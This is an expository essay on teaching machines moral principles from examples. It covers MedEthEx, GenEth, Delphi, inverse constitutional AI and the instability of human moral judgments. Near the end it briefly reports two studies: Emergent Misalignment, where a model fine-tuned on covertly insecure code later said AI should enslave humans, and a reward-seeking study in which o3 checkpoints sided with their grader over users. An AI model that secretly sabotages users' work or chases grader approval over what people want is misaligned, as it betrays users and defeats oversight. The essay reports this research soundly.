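When the program is trained on only the clear cases, its rules give the right verdict and no other in 14 of the 18 cases. If someone notices that the rules recommend both actions for the chemotherapy patient and adds that case, the contradiction disappears. The program then learns the same rule as it did without case 4, and gets 17 verdicts right. If someone then notices the facial-growth patient and adds that case too, the number of correct verdicts drops to 15.

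With the new case added, the program can exclude several negative examples at once with a strict limit on benefit, so it drops a useful limit on harm. The facial-growth verdict is now right, but the virus patient's verdict changes to "try again", and two other refusals get both recommendations. More correct cases will repair this, but for now a correct verdict has made the rule worse, so anyone who corrects a principle this way should recheck the old answers every time.

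A better reply is that the program can ask for the cases it needs. This is *active learning*, and GenEth's suggestions about what kind of case to enter next are a step towards it. Given the three clear cases and the assumption about the direction of each duty, seven verdicts are still open. A program that asks about one of these at a time can settle all seven with four questions: some harm with some benefit, some benefit alone, a large benefit alone and some harm alone. Nobody has to know beforehand where the boundary is. This answers much of the worry about selection, at least where there are few features and the ethicist's answers are consistent.

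People's answers are often less steady than that. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) discusses an experiment in which people repeatedly chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. On some repeated pairs, people departed from their usual choice 10% to 18% of the time, and they seemed to waver more when the choice felt difficult. Many also weighed the patients' features differently from one day to the next.

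Keswani and colleagues simulated people with such habits. In most set-ups, each simulated person ranked patients by a weighted sum of features, and a program tried to learn the weights from up to 50 comparisons. Some programs chose their comparisons and others used random ones. The results depended on what made the answers unreliable:

- While a person's weights stayed fixed, choosing the questions worked better than asking at random.
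- If answers varied mostly when two patients were nearly tied, the better of the two active methods kept its advantage.
- If the weights themselves varied from one question to the next, the advantage mostly disappeared.
- If the person changed their mind after 20 or 30 questions and there were 10 features, the active methods often did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse, because they had built their later questions on outdated answers.

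The near-tie result is encouraging because active learners mostly select cases near the boundary, where people waver most. Changes of mind are harder to handle. Someone working through a series of dilemmas may well revise their views, and Rawls would have thought that a good thing. *Machine Teaching* (2017) recommends letting the human teacher label an example "undecided" and return to it later, since their concept may still be developing.

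Active learning is also limited by the description it starts with. When Keswani and colleagues' simulated people decided by if-then rules but the program assumed a weighted sum, letting the program choose the questions made little difference and sometimes hurt. The advantage also shrank as people relied on more features that the program had no record of. *Machine Teaching* argues that a program that asks only about cases it is uncertain of is unlikely to discover rare groups of examples, because it may be confidently wrong about a whole group.

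The infection that could spread to a newborn is an example of this. No question MedEthEx could ask would cover the newborn, yet the program would present its verdict on that patient with as much certainty as any other. A person who has worked on a maternity ward might think of the case immediately. It therefore seems sensible to use the program to find the boundary among the features it has, and to have people with varied experience look for cases that those features describe badly.

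## Whose judgments should a system learn from?

Once a case has been chosen and described well, someone has to judge it. The judges could be ethicists, the general public, or the people the machine's decisions will affect. These groups often disagree with each other, and many of their members judge the same case differently a few days later.

### Only where ethicists agree

The Andersons want machines to learn from a consensus of ethicists and to stay out of decisions that ethicists disagree about. In the interview that Anderson and colleagues published in 2021, Susan Anderson says that applied ethicists who know the field have an expertise other people lack. Anderson also warns against copying ordinary human values, because people often behave badly and a machine could do better.

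This would leave machines very little to do if ethicists disagreed about most things. But Anderson and Anderson expect a consensus in many of the areas where machines will work, because people are more likely to agree on how machines ought to treat us than on how we ought to treat one another. That is plausible for a care robot. A daughter looking after her father has to weigh his needs against her job, her children and her sleep, and people disagree about how much she owes him. A robot has no such competing needs or obligations, so that disagreement doesn't arise.

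The question of whose judgments to use does arise when a machine has to choose between two people. In *How to Fairly Allocate Scarce Medical Resources*, Krütli, Rosemann and colleagues (2016) asked 1,267 people in Switzerland how fair they found various ways of allocating donor organs. Among lay people, 84% thought it fair to treat the sickest first and 70% thought it fair to follow the waiting list. General practitioners rated allocation by prognosis highest, with 80% calling it fair. Some prominent ethicists reject both lay favourites, arguing that treating the sickest first ignores who will benefit most and that waiting lists favour the well-off, but other ethicists disagree. A program would probably learn a different policy from each of these groups.

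Under the Andersons' rule, a machine should not decide who gets a kidney. But hospitals can't stop allocating kidneys until ethicists agree, so the decision is left to people who disagree just as much as the ethicists do.

### The objection about "needed exceptions"

The Andersons prefer Ross's duties to stricter theories partly because the duties allow for "needed exceptions". Lucas and Comstock (2015) object in *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* that this begs the question. Moral theories disagree about whether the exceptions people usually make are justified, so they think a theory should decide this and nobody should feed the exceptions in as data. They defend *satisficing hedonistic act utilitarianism*, which holds that happiness is the only good and that an action is right if its expected results are good enough, even if another action would do better.

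The dispute affects MedEthEx's antibiotic case, in which the doctor accepts a fully autonomous refusal from a patient who will probably die. Lucas and Comstock imagine a program, HedonMed, that would override such a refusal on the rare occasions when the patient's welfare required it. The ethicist's verdict on the case rules out overriding the refusal before any learning starts. Without that case, MedEthEx gets seven of its 18 answers wrong.

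Lucas and Comstock admit that HedonMed would also start from experts' intuitions, and they ask where else anyone could begin. They even expect it to withhold any decision so inhumane that its users would switch it off. Both sides therefore begin with verdicts but differ over what may overturn them. The Andersons' best reply is that a verdict is evidence, as it was for Rawls, and that a utilitarian who rejects it needs an argument more convincing than the verdict itself.

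This is a good defence of starting from ethicists' judgments, but a weaker one of MedEthEx, which treats every verdict as correct and so could not detect a mistake that all its ethicists shared.

### Letting the public vote

The Andersons used to hold that machines should not act on their own where lives are at stake. In the same interview, Susan Anderson describes a change of mind about driverless cars after discussions with Edmond Awad. Awad had worked on the Moral Machine, a website where visitors choose whom a driverless car should spare in a crash. Anderson argues that driverless cars would kill fewer people than tired and distracted drivers do, but that the public is wary of them. If adopting the majority's view about rare crashes persuades people to accept the cars, fewer people will die.

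This argument supports following the majority without giving any reason to think the majority is right. It would equally support a policy chosen at random, if the public would accept one.

Awad and colleagues add that experts get stuck. A German commission set up in 2016 wrote guidelines for automated vehicles, and the official explanation says that a car may not always save its driver but may not put the driver last either. That doesn't tell a programmer what to do. Awad and colleagues would let citizens break the tie in such cases, under expert supervision. Their method has six steps, which they illustrate with the Moral Machine:

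1. Experts choose the factors that may conflict. Here these are how many people the car spares, whether they are crossing legally, and whether they are male or female.
2. Researchers combine the factors systematically, along with whether the car has to swerve, and pair the outcomes that differ most. This gives eight dilemmas. Each appears once with adults on both sides and once with young people on both sides, for a total of 16.
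3. The public votes. About 1,200 people gave some 15,500 answers, and the majority's choice in each dilemma becomes its verdict.
4. Researchers score each action on six duties, which are to spare people, females, males, adults, the young and the law-abiding. They then work out the duty differentials. In one dilemma, swerving spares two men who are crossing legally and kills a woman who is not. Swerving scores 2 for lawfulness and continuing scores −1, so the differential is 3.
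5. Inductive logic programming turns the differentials into clauses with lower limits, as in GenEth, for the machine to use.
6. A second algorithm, Find-S, produces a policy for people to read. It starts with the narrowest possible clause and loosens it just enough to cover every case.

The majority sided with the people crossing legally in all 16 dilemmas, and Awad and colleagues summarise the policy as sparing the legal over the illegal. One lower limit on lawfulness would therefore have been enough to match the votes. The published machine rule instead has two clauses, with extra limits on the numbers of females, males and young people spared.

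A worse problem is that the published example of Find-S uses verdicts from an invented policy instead of the public's, and the resulting clause also covers the first dilemma with its verdict reversed, so it recommends both actions in that dilemma. Running Find-S by hand on the majority's verdicts gives a clause that requires a lawfulness differential of at least 3, with other limits loose enough for all 16 cases to meet. So the method does recover the majority's policy here, although the published example doesn't show it.

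It is unclear how far that policy extends, because no dilemma set adults against children. A rule based on lawfulness alone would save one adult who crossed legally and kill two children who ran into the road, an outcome nobody voted for. Awad and colleagues give experts control over the factors partly to prevent a "tyranny of the majority", but the experts' choice of dilemmas can also commit the majority to a policy it never considered. They accept that the choice of factors may be biased, and suggest that citizens could help choose them while experts screen the results. They also recommend a nationally representative sample, whereas Moral Machine users are mostly men in their twenties and thirties who went to college.

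Majority voting can also fail when a machine has more than two options. Suppose a third of voters rank three manoeuvres A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Clauses like the Andersons' can represent all three verdicts. But Awad and colleagues accept an action only if no other is strictly preferable to it, so their rule would accept none of the three manoeuvres.

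Awad and colleagues describe a system by Noothigattu and colleagues that learns how each participant would rank all the options, summarises those rankings, and applies a voting rule to the summary to decide new dilemmas. Freedman and colleagues give the public a smaller role in matching kidney donors to patients. Their program first finds the matchings that allow the most transplants, and uses weights learned from the public only to choose among those. This limits the damage a bad public judgment can do.

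### Asking the people affected

It seems fair to consult the people who will live with a machine's decisions, and they know things that others have to imagine. A patient who has spent four years on dialysis has a better idea of what another year would be like than most ethicists do.

But they disagree too. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, summarise earlier research on kidney allocation. Kidney specialists prioritised patients' health and preferred to leave social questions to policymakers. Patients and transplant recipients in the UK and Australia thought both medical facts and personal ones, such as age, were relevant, but they differed on how to balance overall benefit against equal access.

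Rawls would have excluded many of these judges, because he wanted people with nothing to gain or fear from the outcome. An older patient on the waiting list, for example, would gain from a rule that ignores age. People who have already had a transplant may be a reasonable compromise, since they know what the wait is like and may have less at stake. For MedEthEx's dilemma, former patients could say whether they were later glad that a doctor had argued with them, which neither an ethicist nor a voter can know.

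### Would the same person give the same verdict again?

All these proposals assume that people have settled views of the cases they judge. Researchers have tested this by showing people the same pair of hypothetical kidney patients on different days.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, ran up to ten sessions over two weeks, each with 60 choices between two patients. In the larger of their two studies, they analysed the answers of 52 people. Six pairs came up twice in every session, in varying layouts to make them harder to recognise. In one pair, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had waited five years and had an elderly dependant. Patient B would gain 20 years, had waited three and had no dependants. The two also differed in weight and in how much they could work afterwards. Participants chose A 53% of the time.

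On this pair and two other controversial ones, people departed from their own usual choice 12% to 14% of the time. On three pairs where almost everyone agreed, they did so 1% of the time or less. Only five of the 52 people gave consistent answers on all six pairs. People took longer over the answers that broke with their usual choice, so carelessness doesn't seem to explain the inconsistency. They were least consistent when the two patients scored nearly equal under the weights implied by their other answers.

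In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on a larger scale, with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. The average rate of departure ranged from 6% to 20%, and was higher for cases with more trade-offs. The 20% figure is worse than it sounds, because the measure counts whichever answer a person gave less often, and someone who tossed a coin every time would score only about 34% to 38%.

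These results support the Andersons' preference for agreed cases, because the verdicts people share are also the ones they stick to. Suppose a program learns from four verdicts, as MedEthEx did. If each verdict has a 1% chance of being the judge's less usual answer, there is a 4% chance that at least one of them is. If each has a 14% chance, that rises to 45%. But a learner needs cases near the boundary, and people often waver on those. The participants were members of the public, and ethicists may be more consistent.

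Asking people the same question again helps if they merely waver. Taking the majority verdict from three independent answers would reduce a 14% rate to about 5%. But if someone has changed their mind, the majority verdict will still reflect their old answers.

Some participants in the larger experiment relied more and more on the one feature they considered most important. They may have worked out what they really thought, or they may have been tired, and it is hard to tell which from their choices alone. Keswani and colleagues point out that a system should learn from the later answers if participants had worked out their views, but from the earlier answers if they were tired.

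Between January and July 2024, Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 people in the US and asked them to explain their choices between kidney patients. While explaining, four changed their minds about whether a feature of the patients mattered. One first said that a patient's future working hours should not count, then realised that they might indicate quality of life. That change looks like an improvement, and a system that stored only the first opinion would miss it. Six of the 20 were unsure of their judgments, and some participants said that more information about the patients might change their minds.

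The interviews also suggest that some apparent inconsistency comes from reasoning that a simple model cannot represent. Some people counted dependants only as present or absent, reasoning that losing a parent is terrible whether there is one child or two. Others gave waiting time more weight when the patients were otherwise similar. In a model that assigns each feature a fixed weight, such people would appear erratic even if they followed their own rules perfectly.

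### What learners do with conflicting verdicts

Suppose a judge has to choose between a patient who would gain more years of life and a patient with a child. On Monday, the judge picks the first patient. On Tuesday, the judge feels differently about children and picks the parent in an identical case. A strict logical learner fails here because no rule can both cover and exclude the same case.

Now suppose that on Tuesday the parent could also work slightly longer hours after the transplant. With years gained, children and working hours as the features, the differentials in favour of the judge's choices are (1, −1, 0) on Monday and (−1, 1, 1) on Tuesday. A learner like GenEth can fit both. Tuesday's choice differs from the reverse of Monday's only in working hours, so the clause for Tuesday has to require an advantage there. Its loosest form is "prefer whoever will work longer", whatever the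 other differences. The learner has then turned a change of mind about children into a policy of rewarding work, although most of the people interviewed thought working hours should not count at all, and this judge may agree.

A statistical learner is less brittle. If a judge chooses a parent over another patient in eight of ten identical cases, the learner can predict the parent and treat the other two answers as noise. This works well when the judge wavers at random. But if the judge chose the other patient throughout the first week and the parent throughout the second, an average describes a view the judge never held.

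The same methods treat minority verdicts very differently. With a strict logical learner, somebody has to settle any disagreement about a case beforehand. Awad and colleagues do this by majority vote, so the program treats a 51 to 49 split the same as a 95 to 5 split. If the minority's verdicts are attached to slightly different cases, the learner may turn them into odd exceptions, as it did with the working hours.

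Statistical learners can keep some of this information, depending on what they average. Imagine that 60 people care only about waiting time and 40 care only about years of life gained. Patient A has waited one year longer for a kidney, and patient B would gain ten more years of life from it. In a vote, A wins 60 to 40, and the minority loses every time the two considerations conflict. If a program instead averages the weights people give each consideration, A's advantage counts for 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and B's for 0.4 × 10 = 4, so B gets the kidney. The minority prevails when the difference in years gained is large enough, but the majority loses a case it would have won in a vote. The result also depends on counting a year of waiting as equal to a year of life, a moral judgment that someone could easily make by accident when choosing units.

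Another option is to learn a separate model for each person. In the larger kidney experiment, personal models predicted people's choices better than a single model trained on half of everyone's answers. The single model was a fine-tuned GPT-2, an old language model, so the gap may not be due entirely to pooling people's answers. Personal models keep minority views intact until the machine has to act, when somebody has to choose a voting rule to combine them.

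A system could also record how the judges split and refer a case to a person whenever they are too divided. This is a practical way to apply the Andersons' restriction, and it would suit models that learn from large crowds, such as Delphi, a language model trained on people's moral judgments. But it protects only minorities large enough to affect the percentages. The patient in MedEthEx's antibiotic case refuses treatment because of religious beliefs that few people share. If 95% of voters thought the doctor should keep arguing, the system would treat this as a near-consensus and advise the doctor to continue.

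## How do language models generalise from examples of moral judgment?

A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict words from a very large amount of text, including many complaints about rude guests, arguments over broken promises and advice about difficult parents. Researchers can therefore train it on moral cases written as ordinary sentences, without first listing the features of each case or deciding whether a harm counts as 1 or 2. They usually do this by *fine-tuning*, which means taking a model that already handles language and training it further on a smaller set of examples.

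### Delphi and its textbook

The best-known experiment is Delphi, which researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released in 2021. Visitors to its website could type in a situation and get a verdict. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) reports more than four million queries. According to Delphi, killing a bear is wrong, killing a bear to save a child is okay, and killing a bear to please a child is wrong. Delphi distinguished these cases without a list of possible conditions, which XHAIL needed before it could add an "unless" to a rule.

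Delphi learned from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgments, mostly from educated white Americans who do small paid tasks online. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues assembled it from four existing data sets (*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, 2025). About 1.5 million of the judgments come from one of these, Social Chemistry, which contains "rules of thumb" such as "it is kind to protect the feelings of others". The team split these rules into actions and judgments, combined the actions with different contexts, and reversed some judgments to make false statements for Delphi to reject. A single human opinion could therefore become several training cases.

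Much of Delphi's training data consists of everyday rules of thumb turned into cases, although Jiang and colleagues present the model as learning from examples instead of rules. A rule of thumb is already a small principle, so people had done some of the generalising before training began.

Delphi's accuracy on unseen examples from the Norm Bank was 92.8%, based on crowdworkers' ratings of 1,000 answers. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 60.2%, or 82.8% with 30 examples in its prompt, and GPT-4 scored 79.5% without examples. These models are now old, and Delphi had been trained on the same kind of question. Delphi reached 86.9% after training on only 0.1% of the examples, fewer than 2,000 cases, and the full set raised this only to 93.2%. Either most of the test questions were easy or the model had already learned most of what it needed from ordinary text, and probably both are true. General-purpose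 models now do well on cases where people agree, without special training on a collection like the Norm Bank. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), which uses 1,618 dilemmas from an online advice forum, finds that these models' verdicts closely match people's when people largely agree.

### Where Delphi went wrong

Delphi soon became better known for its mistakes than for its successes. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi judged it okay to spend $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children, and that visitors easily got it to produce racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts. The website added a disclaimer within days, and soon afterwards required visitors to tick three boxes before asking anything.

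Delphi had trouble with the query "performing genocide if it creates jobs". Jiang and colleagues say that the Norm Bank had too few trade-offs of this kind. That is understandable, because people seldom write down verdicts that nobody doubts. Delphi had plenty of everyday cases but lacked some of these obvious ones, whereas MedEthEx needed cases near the boundary between two verdicts.

The team also tested Delphi for prejudice by combining 38 human rights with 213 social groups, as in "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of these statements, and with about 6% of those about groups defined by wealth or class. When the statements said that people "should have" the right, disagreement fell to 0.2%. This drop suggests that many of the original errors were answers to the factual question of whether poor people actually have the right, although the team counts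 any disagreement as evidence of bias. Delphi also called eating with the left hand in India normal, although people there consider it unclean.

*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objects that a model like Delphi can at best reproduce what a poll of the people behind its data would show. That is true, but MedEthEx also reproduced its ethicist's views. The objection has more force against Delphi because of who the judges were. Jiang and colleagues say they are carrying out Rawls's 1951 procedure on a large scale, but Rawls screened his judges and excluded verdicts reached by applying a principle. Delphi's Norm Bank relies on whoever took the paid tasks, and many of its entries started out as principles. Rawls also wanted a result in ordinary language, whereas Delphi's is a network with 11 billion parameters.

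### Adding rules to Delphi

The team tried two repairs. For the first, it collected about 78,000 queries from the public website, many of them about race, gender and other identities, and paid people to correct Delphi's answers. Training on the corrections cut the share of answers that disagreed with human rights from 1.3% to 0.7%. GenEth relies on an ethicist to think of cases that expose gaps, whereas unpaid users of the website exposed Delphi's gaps by trying to get embarrassing answers from it.

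The second repair, DelphiHYBRID, adds explicit rules. It handles "shooting a bear to save your child" as follows:

1. A language model rewords the situation, and a parser splits it into parts such as "shooting a bear" and "save your child".
2. Delphi judges the original, each rewording and each part.
3. Ten principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert's account of common morality, such as "do not kill", supply further judgments. Another model helps by predicting likely causes and effects of the action.
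4. The program links judgments that contradict each other, looks for the set that violates the fewest logical constraints, and derives the verdict from that.

DelphiHYBRID was 3.7 percentage points more accurate than Delphi on morally charged trick questions from the website, and 2 points less accurate on the Norm Bank. So the rules helped where examples were scarce and slightly reduced accuracy where they were plentiful. Jiang and colleagues connect the design to Rawls's reflective equilibrium, but it covers only half of that method, because a conflict can change the verdict on a case but never one of the ten principles.

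### Recovering principles from verdicts

Gert's principles came from a book. Another approach is to extract the principles from the verdicts themselves. Some developers give a language model a written list of principles, called a *constitution*, and train other models on the judgments it makes with that list. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, run this process backwards. Their training cases are pairs of replies to the same request, and the verdict says which reply somebody preferred. The program looks for a short list of principles that would let a language model reproduce as many of the verdicts as possible. It works in five steps:

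1. A language model sees one pair with its verdict and proposes principles that might explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. The program groups proposals with similar meanings.
3. It keeps one proposal from each group, chosen at random.
4. It tests these on the training pairs. For each pair, the model reports which reply the principle favours, or that the principle is irrelevant.
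5. It drops principles that do more harm than good and those that apply to less than 10% of the pairs. It then ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones and keeps the top few.

A model given the finished constitution then judges pairs of replies, and guessing would match half the original verdicts. A high score alone doesn't show that the constitution helped, because the model might have agreed with the verdicts without it. Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed all the verdicts in one data set, so that the worse reply counted as better. GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed verdicts on unseen pairs without a constitution. With one extracted from 65 pairs, it matched 66% on average over six runs, with a standard deviation of about 8 points, so the constitution contained information about the verdicts. When the verdicts were not reversed, a constitution made almost no difference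 to the score.

The testing in steps 4 and 5 is essential. When Findeis and colleagues picked principles at random instead, agreement with the reversed verdicts fell to 41%. A model given one pair can generate many plausible reasons for the verdict, most of them wrong or useless for other pairs. *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) likewise reports that the proposed principles were often heavily tailored to the one example they came from.

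The content of the list also varies from run to run. On the unreversed verdicts, three of six constitutions included a principle in favour of wordy or repetitive replies, while at least one favoured concise replies. Findeis and colleagues point out that a principle can fit the verdicts even if nobody used it to reach them. A preference for long replies might arise because longer replies tend to contain more information. It is still useful to know that a data set can be read as rewarding wordiness, because a model trained on it might learn to be wordy.

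In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the method by dropping weak principles early and showing the model where a middling principle succeeds and fails, so that it can write a better one. The rewritten principles often contain exceptions. For example, one favours specific details except when the user wants a short answer. This exception follows the "wrong unless" pattern from answer set programming, but the model finds it without a list of permitted conditions.

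Accuracy improved only slightly. Across three data sets and six language models, the share of unseen verdicts that a model reproduced rose from 64.5% to 65.5%, so the models still failed to match about a third. Some of these errors are probably due to inconsistency in the human verdicts, which no principle could reproduce.

Very different constitutions can also match the verdicts almost equally well. With the original method, one model's constitution for a set of conversations matched 65.7% of the verdicts and another's matched 66.0%. The first includes paying attention to relationships and describing meals in more detail. The second includes inviting the user to elaborate, giving advice on cash flow and not mentioning earlier failed recipes. Anyone who saw only one of these constitutions might think it described what the judges valued.

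### Who combines the principles?

Clifford and colleagues argue that a constitution is not yet a decision rule, because it doesn't specify how to resolve conflicts between its principles. Ross likewise gave no rule for reaching a verdict when his duties conflict. In Inverse Constitutional AI, a language model resolves these conflicts in a way that nobody can see.

One way to measure the gap is to keep the principles fixed and change how the program combines them. Clifford and colleagues compared a language model that reads the whole list with a simple majority vote among the principles. The two methods gave the same verdict on 73% of pairs with the original method's principles and 78% with the rewritten ones. The individual votes are also uncertain. When two different models both rated an original principle as relevant, their votes on which reply it favoured matched 72% of the time. Repeated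 runs of a single model matched only 80.5% of the time. If every vote has the same chance of differing from the model's usual answer, that chance is about 11%, close to the 12% to 14% rate at which people wavered over controversial pairs of kidney patients.

The program could instead learn a decision tree that anyone could follow, but Clifford and colleagues prove that a tree needs at least 2¹⁴ = 16,384 endpoints to imitate a majority vote of 29 principles. A tree that applies the first relevant principle in a fixed order needs only 59. Small trees therefore tend to rank principles instead of weighing them, even when weighing fits the verdicts better.

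With the rewritten principles, the majority vote reproduced 64.6% of the verdicts, almost as many as the language model did. This is encouraging because people can follow a vote count by hand, which leaves only the individual votes obscure. However, most of these data concern whether a reply is helpful and well written. Counting votes may work less well when one principle is about format and another is about somebody's life.

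The differences from GenEth are large:

| | GenEth's driving example | Delphi | Inverse Constitutional AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cases | 6 | About 1.7 million | 65 pairs in the main test |
| Who chooses the features? | An ethicist | Nobody, since the network forms its own | A language model proposes them and a program filters them |
| Can people inspect the principle? | Yes, including the cases behind each clause | No | They can read the list but not how the model applies it |

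The numbers of cases are not quite comparable, because the language models had also learned from the text in their earlier training. GenEth started with nothing, so an ethicist had to put much more information into each of its six cases.

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) takes its features from inside the reward model, a network that scores replies. A sparse autoencoder breaks the network's internal activity into many separate features. There are too many for people to label, so GPT-4o reads the texts that activate a feature and describes what they have in common. One feature, for instance, responds to privacy, respect and responsible communication. People can then see which features go with replies that humans prefer. But the labels are another model's guesses, and "respect" in a label may cover something quite different from what an ethicist would mean by it.

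### What fine-tuning picks up

Besides reading out a principle, we can find out what a model has learned by looking at which new cases it gets right. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*, trained a small model to sort situations by the broad moral concern involved, such as fairness or authority. It learned its training cases well but did much worse on new ones. For a simplified version of the task, they increased the training set from 1,000 cases to as many as 210,000. Accuracy on new cases did not improve on one data set and barely improved on the other. By contrast, more examples kept helping on an ordinary language task, deciding whether a text is positive or negative.

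Liu and colleagues blame the gap between wording and moral meaning. Throwing a child out of his own birthday party and hiding a drug habit from one's mother both fall under "authority" in their data, but the descriptions have almost nothing in common. Guarini had the same worry about "Jack rapes Jill" and "Huey enslaves Dewey".

They then fine-tuned two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to give verdicts. For each test case, they measured which training cases had similar representations inside the model. In at least 97% of test cases, the model was more likely to repeat the judgments from the similar half of the sample than those from the other half. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model's verdicts also come from these representations, and similar cases ought to get similar verdicts. What the similar cases have in common matters more. The ten most helpful training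 cases often involved a different moral concern from the test case, which supports Liu and colleagues' view that the models rely on wording. But models learn to sort positive from negative texts well, even though only about half of the helpful examples in that task shared the test example's label.

Larger models can generalise much further than anyone intended. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes without telling the user. The model then gave harmful answers to some questions unrelated to programming, including that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of these questions, about 20% of its answers were harmful, while the original model gave no harmful answers.

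The descriptions "write insecure code" and "act against the user's interests" both fit those 6,000 examples. The model's behaviour matched the broader description, perhaps because in ordinary text people who secretly sabotage a customer's software tend to be bad in other ways too. No programmer chose this inductive bias, but it may also be useful, since a model could generalise from a few well-chosen examples of honesty to situations that nobody thought to include.

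A model can also learn about whoever is judging it. In *reinforcement learning*, a model tries out answers, a person or program grades them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in the run sided more with the grader.

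That is one run with one model, and the conflict was artificial. But it illustrates a problem for any learner that can represent its grader. "Do what is right" and "do what the grader will approve" give the same answer wherever the grader judges correctly. Only a case that the grader would get wrong can separate the two, and somebody other than the grader has to notice the mistake. MedEthEx could not have learned to please its ethicist, because its inputs contained nothing about the ethicist.

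### Do explained reasons generalise further?

Because examples can leave new cases open, developers could also tell the model why each verdict is right. For example, the verdicts on a clear-headed patient at slight risk and a confused one who may die left open what to do about a clear-headed patient who may die. If the verdict on the confused patient had come with the explanation "because the patient doesn't understand the choice", a learner that could use it would have had good grounds to accept a clear-headed patient's refusal even when the patient may die. In Horty's model of precedent, stated reasons likewise help decide cases that earlier verdicts leave open.

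There is less evidence that this works for language models than the argument might suggest. Han reviews AI research in *Why do We Need to Employ Exemplars in Moral Education?* and concludes that learning from examples beats following rules. But those are "if-then" rules that programmers write by hand, so we can learn little from the comparison about examples with explanations attached.

Liu and colleagues tested this more directly by training some models to give a verdict immediately and others to state a rule of thumb first, such as "if you crash into someone's car, you should pay for their repairs". They scored each verdict from 0 to 1 by how many words it shared with the human one. For one of their models, stating a rule first raised the score from 0.23 to 0.46 on one data set but lowered it from 0.07 to 0.06 on the other. Naming the broad moral concern first raised the scores to 0.46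 and 0.31. Liu and colleagues suspect that the longer rules were harder to learn. Rules of thumb also state what to do more than why. And because the model has to write the rule itself when it meets a new case, a bad rule can lead to a bad verdict.

The insecure-code experiment offers better evidence that reasons matter. Betley and colleagues also trained a model on insecure code that users had requested for a computer security class, and this model did not give harmful answers to other questions. The assistant still wrote code with security holes, but a few words of context gave the code an innocent purpose, so "act against the user's interests" no longer described the examples well.

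In January 2026 the AI company Anthropic adopted this approach for Claude, its family of language models. Claude's new constitution replaces a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways. One of its examples is a rule to always recommend professional help when someone discusses their emotions. If Claude learned to follow this rule even when it didn't help the person, it might also learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about them. As with the insecure code, the worry is that training a model on a narrow behaviour will change how it behaves more broadly.

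Models still have to interpret an explanation, and Clifford and colleagues' results show how often they disagree about a single sentence. Developers also can't learn which reasons a model used just by asking it, because *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) finds that some models justify their choices with more advanced moral reasoning than the choices themselves reflect. Anthropic kept firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. This seems sensible, because a model that is given a reason can make an exception wherever the reason seems not to apply, and in a few areas making an exception by mistake would be much worse than failing to make a justified one.

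## How can one tell whether a learned principle is right?

A principle can fit all its training cases and still be wrong about other cases. The obvious check is to ask the program questions and compare its verdicts with those of people who did not help build it. Anderson and Anderson tried something close to this with GenEth and called it an Ethical Turing Test, after Alan Turing's proposal to test whether a machine can think by comparing its conversation with a person's. In their version, ethicists and the program judge the same dilemmas, and the program passes if a significant number of its answers match the ethicists' answers.

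### Five ethicists and 28 questions

The test had 28 multiple-choice questions in four areas: reminding patients to take medication, reconsidering treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Five ethicists each answered every question, for a total of 140 answers. The program's verdict matched 123 of these, or 88%.

That figure overstates the program's performance. About 60% of the questions were training cases, which GenEth's principles were built to fit. Those questions test whether other ethicists share the verdicts used to train the program, but not how well it generalises. Also, one of the five judges was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program every time. Without that judge, the score is 95 out of 112, or 85%.

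The other four ethicists disagreed with the program on three, three, four and seven questions. These 17 disagreements involved 11 of the 28 questions. Anderson and Anderson reply that a majority of the ethicists agreed with the program on every question, which they take as a sign of consensus.

This reply depends on counting the project's ethicist. If no question had more than two dissenters, the 17 disagreements over 11 questions must come from six questions with two dissenters and five with one. On those six, the vote was three to two, with the project's ethicist in the majority and the outsiders evenly split. The outsiders alone therefore gave the program a majority on 22 questions rather than 28.

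The program matched 95 of the outsiders' answers, the most that any set of verdicts could have matched given how those answers divided. Two outsiders picked at random would have agreed 77% of the time on average, so the program agreed with the outsiders more often than they agreed with one another. But a program that gave the opposite verdict on all six questions where the outsiders split evenly would also have matched 95.

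Disagreement was greatest over treatment reconsideration, the dilemma MedEthEx was built for, so other ethicists might not have called all 18 of its verdicts correct. Anderson and Anderson say that a machine is less likely to work in such a sensitive area anyway. They also expect agreement to rise if they reword the questions to "more pointedly reflect the ethical features involved". It probably would, but identifying those features is part of the ethical judgment, and people answering the reworded questions would have less of it to do.

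### Right verdicts from a wrong principle

Even perfect agreement would be weak evidence if the questions were too easy or too few. The rule that MedEthEx learns without its facial-growth case gets 17 of 18 verdicts right even though it ignores benefit to the patient. Someone who tested it on a few random cases would probably not notice the flaw.

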